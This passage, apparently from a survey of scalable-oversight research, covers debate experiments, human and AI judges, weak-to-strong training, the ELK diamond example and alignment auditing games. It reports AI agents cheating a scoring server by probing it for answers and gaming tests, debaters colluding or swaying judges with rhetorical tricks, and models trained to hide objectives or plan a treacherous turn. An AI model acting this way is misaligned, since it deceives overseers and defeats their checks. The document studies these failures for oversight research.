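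The first three gains are statistically significant, although the one for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a June 2026 update, adds mathematics problems and says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

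Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, it matters for human oversight. A superintelligent critic would surely be better than a person at spotting wrong answers. The person would still have to check the critic's objections, which becomes harder as the capability gap grows.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated the results if each side used the attempt that did best with the judge. On programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but choosing the most effective critiques didn't measurably improve accuracy further.

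Kenton and colleagues saw the opposite in preliminary tests, where critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because over a long training run a solver could learn tricks that beat a fixed critic on every question, and picking the best of a few attempts would not reveal them. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main analysis and acknowledges that its method cannot detect small benefits from a better critic.

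### What mathematics problems cannot show about goals

A final answer is very weak evidence about the goal of the model that produced it. A model that will later take a treacherous turn could write the same solutions as a well-behaved one and earn the same rewards, and the critic would have nothing to object to. Even bad reasoning doesn't lower the accuracy figures if the final answer is correct.

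The experiment may still bear on a model's goals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded for small deceptions could develop a general habit of ignoring what people want. For example, a coding model might discover that it can change the tests instead of fixing the program. If a critic exposed this during training, the habit might never form. This possibility is their main reason for working on debate, but they tested only mathematics, not whether the solver became more honest elsewhere.

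Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. The solver and the critic are the same model, so if it already had a hidden goal, the critic could withhold criticism of a solution that served it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that misaligned debaters "could easily collude". They plan to begin with a model that is not yet misaligned enough to collude, so someone must establish this by other means before the debates start.

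The capability gap between the judge and the debaters was also small. The judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help and came from the same family of models as the debaters. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, so they leave little room for obfuscated arguments.

Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. To measure progress on such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of the correct answers. This could work for today's models but, like sandwiching, it needs a judge that is better than the model in training.

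## How well people judge AI debates

Google DeepMind used an AI model as the judge in its experiment, but Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges. Debate works only if people side with the truth more often than with a skilled liar.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. A similar study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), traced most of the judges' wrong verdicts to weak arguments from the honest side, which often chose unhelpful quotations. Newer studies test whether a debate can correct what people already believe.

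### Debates about little-known science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several related experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each one, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, but no outside expert checked them.

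About half of the judges began with a false belief about the broader topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also get a narrower question wrong, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported early research.

In the main experiment, each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate about them and then picked again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

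The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is a poor score when guessing between two answers would get 50%. The number of judges who answered correctly rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and with so few people the final score is not clearly better than guessing. Barnes and colleagues wanted their judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

Another group of judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that the debate had changed their view of the topic as a whole, although this score was not significantly above chance either.

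In consultancy, where judges questioned a single AI arguing for an assigned statement, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, and they became more confident. They had started ten points higher than the judges who read debates, so they had less room to improve, and the two groups' final scores differed by only nine points.

Judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering were right more often when they were more confident. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the verdicts. Developers could train a model on the confident verdicts alone, but about a quarter of those would still be wrong.

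### Judges with strong opinions

People may resist a good argument if they already feel strongly about the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Even people with mainstream views can get a specific claim wrong, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

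The debaters were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the judges could question them during three rounds. The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after the debate.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups improved by about seven points with debate. For the sceptical judges, however, debate was not significantly better than consultancy.

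Much of debate's advantage came from keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for a false answer, judges who had started with the true one kept it only about half the time. Having an opponent contradict the consultant clearly helps in that situation.

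In both studies, though, the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. An AI system in normal use would choose its own answer and usually be right, so people would have good reason to trust it. To be useful, debate would then have to lead people to the right answer more often than accepting whatever the system says.

### Checking an AI's answer online

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied overseers in this more realistic position. It began by reanalysing chat transcripts from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help outscored both the model and unaided people. Bowman's team suggested that careful questioning contributed to this result.

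Another possible explanation, suggested by Recchia and colleagues, is that many participants answered the specialist exam questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This fits the transcripts, in which conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. People did best when they did not consult the model at all.

This strategy can produce a good score without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and a model gets 70% right, both on those 20 and on the other 80. If the person answers the 20 and copies the model on the rest, the expected score is 20 + 56 = 76. That is six points higher than the model's score alone, even though the person caught none of the errors in the copied answers. The advantage disappears once the model also knows those 20 answers.

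The transcripts do not prove that participants did this, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories, where participants had no prior knowledge to use.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted them would score 75%.

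In the smaller experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a model. The half who only chatted scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. The other half first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer, and scored 73%. Those arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong.

The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* examines 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a consistently wrong model.

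The main experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of GPT-4's suggested questions to look into.

After their research, people with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, confused by a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research had some value, because people's confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But because their confidence still rose, checking made them less likely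 to reject a wrong answer.

The list probably failed because its suggestions were not very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An overseer who asks a system how to check its work may get bad advice in the cases where the system is mistaken.

Recchia and colleagues found no benefit, but they write that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple methods on two-choice questions and did not test multi-turn debates. Expert judges, or questions that are easier to check, might give better results. But they knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method did better than they would with a leading model that simply argued for its own answer. The experiments by Rahman and by Carro do not fill this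 gap, because their consultants argued for assigned answers.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

A debater can also win votes by means unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: framing the case early, committing logical fallacies, adding jargon or making the speech longer. The side with the trick accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

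Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. The result may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

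Only 30% of the judges identified which side had used a trick. Those who did voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A warning might therefore help judges, but the researchers did not test one.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories rather than from speaking order.

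The researchers told the debaters to use these tricks, so the experiment does not show whether debaters would discover them in training. The solver in Google DeepMind's experiment did discover tricks of its own, although it used them on an AI judge.

### One judge or five

Careless mistakes partly cancel out over many debates, but systematic errors do not, because people make them in the same direction each time. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A debate usually narrows to one disputed claim, so a dishonest debater may only need to steer it towards a claim that people reliably misjudge.

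Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If the five judges vote independently, the jury is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one judge. If all five learned what they know from the same unreliable website, they are right and wrong about the same questions, so the jury is also right only 60% of the time. In an intermediate case, the judges might vote together on half of the questions and independently on the rest.

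| Judges' errors | One judge | Five judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 60% | 64% | 79% |
| Always shared | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Adding judges helps a great deal if their errors are independent, but not at all if they always make the same errors. In the middle row, no number of judges can raise the score above 80%. All these figures also hold only if nobody chooses the questions to exploit the jury's weaknesses. A dishonest debater who knew the website's errors could steer every debate towards them, and a jury that had read only that website would reach the wrong verdict each time.

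Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining their judges' verdicts in small groups. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the best final result for human judges in the study.

Most of that gain came from the debates. Individual judges in these groups were already right about 61% of the time after a debate, and weighted voting added only about four points. The results cover 72 groups, too few to distinguish that four-point difference from luck.

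Discussing the debate did not help judges either. Some discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Others discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

Even if their errors were independent, it would take about 115 judges who are each right 57.6% of the time for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Adding people also cannot supply knowledge that none of them has. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat the lack of expertise needed to check an answer as a separate bottleneck from biased judgement.

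### AI models as judges

Replacing people with AI models would make large juries cheap. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, with mixed results:

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
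| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement of GPT-5.2 and the decline of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think the models' training data probably already included the relevant facts, so the debates added little new information. The paper's title contrasts humans who correct themselves with AI models that do not, but this contrast refers to improvement rather than overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell six points and was still far higher than that of the human judges.

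AI judges can also overlook a flaw that a debater has pointed out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 wrong verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Pro on a logical reasoning task. Eleven came from the judge's mistakes in logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges, after instructing some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Judges who were outvoted after the debate could change their answers during a discussion. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief gave up the wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

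This is weak evidence that wrong minorities hold out longer than right ones, which would be a problem for any jury that deliberates. In the three-judge panels, the difference was not significant after the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence. The instructions may also have made some judges stubborn, and the researchers did not look for the same pattern in people.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of the outvoted judges who held the false belief switched to the right answer, while 11.1% of those who held the true belief abandoned it. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so they cannot tell whether the models or the personas caused the reversal.

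Combining different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, the best of ten three-judge juries was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors.

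## Training a strong model with a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong supervision requires less of overseers than debate, where a judge has to follow the arguments well enough to pick the right side. Overseers label examples as well as they can, and developers train the stronger model on those labels, hoping it will do better than the people who wrote them. Nobody can test this yet with people and a superintelligent system, so researchers use a small AI model as the teacher and a larger one as the student.

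### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in 2023. For each task, they trained a small model (the teacher) on correct answers and used it to label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained one copy of a much larger model (the student) only on the teacher's labels and another copy on correct answers, and compared the teacher with both.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it matches the copy trained on correct answers.

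| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, and up to about 0.4 when the gap was small |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but they did worst on the preference task, which is what the reward model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chess results were also discouraging for large capability gaps, because the PGR fell as the student got bigger while the teacher stayed the same. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

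Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But the same reward strengthens the student's mistake when the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is right.

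### Why a student can do better than its teacher

A student that reproduced every one of its teacher's labels would have a PGR of 0. A student can do better than its teacher if it already knows a lot about the task and the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn.

Suppose a weak teacher model labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 300 of them wrong at random. The stronger student model can already tell from its pretraining whether a reviewer liked a film. Labelling reviews on that basis matches 700 of the teacher's labels, and no simple rule matches many more, because the mistakes have no pattern. The student will probably learn to label reviews this way and get new ones almost perfectly right.

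Now suppose the teacher's 300 mistakes are on the 300 longest reviews. A student could match all 1,000 labels by recognising whether the reviewer liked the film and reversing the answer for long reviews. The teacher is as accurate as before, but the student can now learn a simple rule that reproduces its mistakes. Length is a spurious correlation here, a feature that helps predict the labels but has nothing to do with the right answer.

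Burns and colleagues tested this by making several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. The student often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but it quickly learned them when they were on the longest texts. In a more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002, because the student only had to repeat the verdict. Even when training rewarded confidence, the PGR dropped from about 0.8 to 0.05.

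With ordinary labels, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, but students copied more of them as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple networks, where the student corrected labels early in training but could lose the gain later. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but Burns and colleagues could identify that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

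### The human simulator

Copying could be a bigger problem when the teachers are people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are good at predicting what a person would say. They have had much less practice at predicting the mistakes of a small AI model.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrated this danger in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses a series whose video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks fine. The AI must have worked out in some form that the swap would happen, or it could not have predicted the video correctly.

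To ask the AI about this, developers add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label. Two different kinds of reporter could do well in that training. One, a direct translator, reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

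| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it, but the labeller misses this | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| After training, a thief leaves a perfect fake | None | Stolen | Safe |

The first two cases favour neither reporter. In the third, the label is wrong, so training penalises the direct translator for being right. Weak labels contain many such mistakes, and each one favours the human simulator if the simulator can predict it. The last case is the one people need help with, and the human simulator is useless there.

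Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault and try to fool the labellers. The operator knows what happened, so they can supply correct labels. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick that people can think of. It would still miss a trick that depends on physics unknown to people.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers vary but contain no information about the diamond.

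The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, looks for training methods that would succeed even in the worst case. These counterexamples therefore show that good performance on human labels cannot rule out a human simulator, not that training will produce one.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better weak-to-strong methods than people had. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, much like the task on which the 2023 students did worst.

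Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion and shared its findings with the others on a forum. Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but they still reached almost three times the human score.

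The correct answers were on a separate server. Agents could submit predictions any number of times, and the server returned a PGR for each submission. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were therefore using the test questions to choose between methods. The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the winning method would do on fresh questions.

### Rewarding answers that survive a swap

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for preferring the same reply whichever one comes first. It works like this:

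1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders and record its activations.
2. Search the activations, without using any labels, for a signal that reverses when the replies change places. A judgment about which reply is better should do this.
3. The signal sorts the pairs into two groups but does not reveal which group means "the first reply is better". Choose the reading that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
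4. Select training examples, strongly favouring pairs on which the signal and the teacher agree.
5. Train the student briefly on these examples, showing each pair in both orders.
6. Make small random changes to the student's weights and score the results on 200 pairs without labels. Shift the weights in the direction that scores better, and repeat.

The method trains 16 students in this way and combines their answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

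The score in step 6 multiplies consistency by confidence. Let p be the probability that the student gives to the first reply being better, and let q be the probability it gives to whichever reply comes first after the swap. A consistent student has q = 1 − p. The score for one pair is:

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

| Student's behaviour with replies A and B | p (A first) | q (B first) | Score |
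|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A both times | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers B both times | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If A is the better reply, a student that always prefers B gets the same score as one that always prefers A. Only the teacher's labels, used in steps 3 to 5, push the student towards A. The teacher does little more than indicate which reply to prefer, and the rest comes from what the student already represents. A human simulator could also score well, since it could give a person's mistaken preference just as firmly whichever reply comes first.

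### Results on other tasks

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics answers and computer code, with no changes except to settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before any training, and these were much poorer for code.

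They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's training systems. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method had reached only 0.78, well below the best.

That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the label using the student's initial preference. Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because they allowed only a one-letter answer with no reasoning first. A single trial of one method is little evidence about the others, but it shows that a PGR measured on small models can be a poor guide to results on a large one.

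### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked. They also grouped programs by which AI model had probably written them, and then used the groups to guess which were correct.
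- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a student from different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

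Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and it recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Results alone would have been misleading, because the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on a separate set of test questions that the researchers had chosen to differ from the training data. But a person who read that a method ignored the teacher could see the problem at once.

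So people here caught workers that were more capable than they were, or at least faster, by looking at how the work was done. People could do this because they still understood the methods, and Wen and colleagues say checking an idea took far less time than inventing one. The researchers expect this to change if developers reward agents only for scores, since the agents may then produce methods that are hard for people to verify.

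### What the student must already have learned

Several 2026 papers examine when a weaker model's labels help. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 snapshots of two open models from pretraining and trained each snapshot to predict people's preferences, using labels from a model about a seventh of its size.

The earliest snapshots did not beat their teacher. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. Students did better if, before training on weak labels, a simple classifier could easily read the relevant concept from their activations. On one model and dataset, how easily the classifier could do this accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. This is consistent with the explanation that weak labels mostly point a student towards something it has already learned.

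The number of labels can matter too. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. They proved that a student can beat a teacher of the same capacity if the number of labels falls within a certain range. The student learns too little about the task if it has too few labels, and can reproduce the teacher's errors in detail if it has too many. They cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which also found that too many labels remove the student's advantage. Human overseers who responded to a poor result by labelling more examples could therefore make it worse.

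### Learning when to trust the teacher

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the teacher's activations, whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. They then used the network to choose which of the teacher's labels to keep for other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the teachers and students.

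| Task and models | Teacher | Student, untrained | Student, random weak labels | Student, trusted weak labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

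In the first two rows, training on the trusted labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones, but so did training on labels chosen at random. The student models were already much stronger than their teachers before training, and most of the benefit came simply from training on the task.

In the third row, the student scored higher with trusted labels than with correct ones. The network tended to select easier puzzles. It also accepted some moves that the dataset counted as wrong but that a strong chess program rated higher than the official answer. Replacing those moves with the official answers lowered the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles mattered more. In the last row, the teacher was four times as accurate as the one in the row above, yet its student scored 13 points lower than it could with correct labels.

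This approach would be hard to use with human teachers. Nobody can read a person's activations in this way, so developers would need another sign of which labels to trust, and they would have to learn it from questions with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Moving from problems that people can check to ones they cannot may be even harder.

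### Two equally accurate teachers

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a teacher's accuracy does not determine how useful it is. Its usefulness depends on which of its errors the student learns.

Suppose a teacher estimates house prices, and the student is given only the floor area of each house. If the teacher overvalues large houses and undervalues small ones, the student will learn to do the same. If the teacher estimates too high on sunny days and too low on rainy ones, the student cannot learn this error because its input doesn't include the weather, and the error averages out over many houses.

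In the simplest version of their model, the student's error is the error it would make even with correct labels, plus the part of the teacher's error that it inherits. Li and Cai mention two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This is one way to arrive at those figures:

| | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|
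| Error that the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Error that the student cannot learn | 4 | 1 |
| Teacher's total error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's error with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's total error | 3 | 6 |

The first student improves on its teacher and the second does worse. Li and Cai also prove that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data, however much there is, whether training on the first teacher's labels will help or do harm. They describe a case of each kind, and the two look identical to anyone without correct answers. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to tell the two apart.

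The proofs cover students that learn linearly, and the experiments use artificial data, so the results may not apply well to large language models. But Burns and colleagues saw something similar in language models when they gave students equally accurate labels with different mistakes. A panel of experts who are right 90% of the time could be a worse teacher than a panel that is right 80% of the time, if the more accurate panel's mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn.

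### Replacing the small model with a person

Burns and colleagues assume that a model fresh from pretraining is capable but has no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. Their experiments do not test a student that has its own goals. Such a student could learn the labels well and still plan a treacherous turn.

The student's disagreements with people would also be hard to interpret. If a person labels a program as safe and the student calls it dangerous, the student may have noticed something the person missed, but it may also be mistaken or have a reason to keep people from running the program. In the experiments, the correct label shows which model was right.

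Researchers used correct labels at almost every stage, including to train the teachers, compare the methods, decide when to stop training and learn which labels to trust. With a superintelligent system, developers would have to do all this on problems that people can check and hope that the method still worked on harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried something like this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, or slightly worse. The results were more encouraging on language tasks, where large models trained on easy examples often did well.

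Human writing also covers most of the tasks in these experiments, so the students had probably seen similar questions with good answers. Knowledge that nobody has written down might be harder to draw out. As a partial test of this, Burns and colleagues used an old image-recognition program to teach models that had learned from pictures without labels. The teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the better student 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when that student learned from correct labels. This is a PGR of about 0.4. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone describe, at least when people know the categories.

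A PGR of 1 would not remove the student's own mistakes. On a selection of the language tasks, models trained on correct answers were right 82% of the time on average, so a student that matched them would have a PGR of 1 but get 18% of the answers wrong. Christiano and colleagues limit their goal in a similar way by counting an answer as a failure only if the model has the knowledge to give a better one.

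The method might still help when the student has the information to correct a fault but does not use it. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels and then used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the students' activations. The classifier was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the students' own answers were. The students' activations therefore contained information that their answers did not reflect, although the researchers needed correct labels to find it.

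A hidden inconsistency could be a fault of this kind. Sparrow, the DeepMind model that wrote racist poems, had already learned to avoid racist statements in factual answers. Labels or a consistency test covering both poems and factual questions might have made its behavior consistent, but only if somebody had thought to test poems. If a superintelligent system had instead learned a false belief that was consistent with everything else it knew, the labels could not elicit a better answer, because the system would not have one.

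## Audits of models trained to have a hidden objective

Weak-to-strong training may improve a model's answers, but it does not reveal whether the model has an aim of its own. An alignment audit is an investigation of what a model is really disposed to do. Researchers measure how well audits work with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other people try to find it without being told what it is.

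Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for later auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which predict how highly people will rate an answer, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams investigated the model and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The aim is visible only through many separate habits, 52 of them in a public copy of the model, so an auditor could notice several without seeing what connects them.

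### AI agents as auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes giving the same challenge to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate parts of its activations into concepts people can read.

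A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agents would do on new models, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

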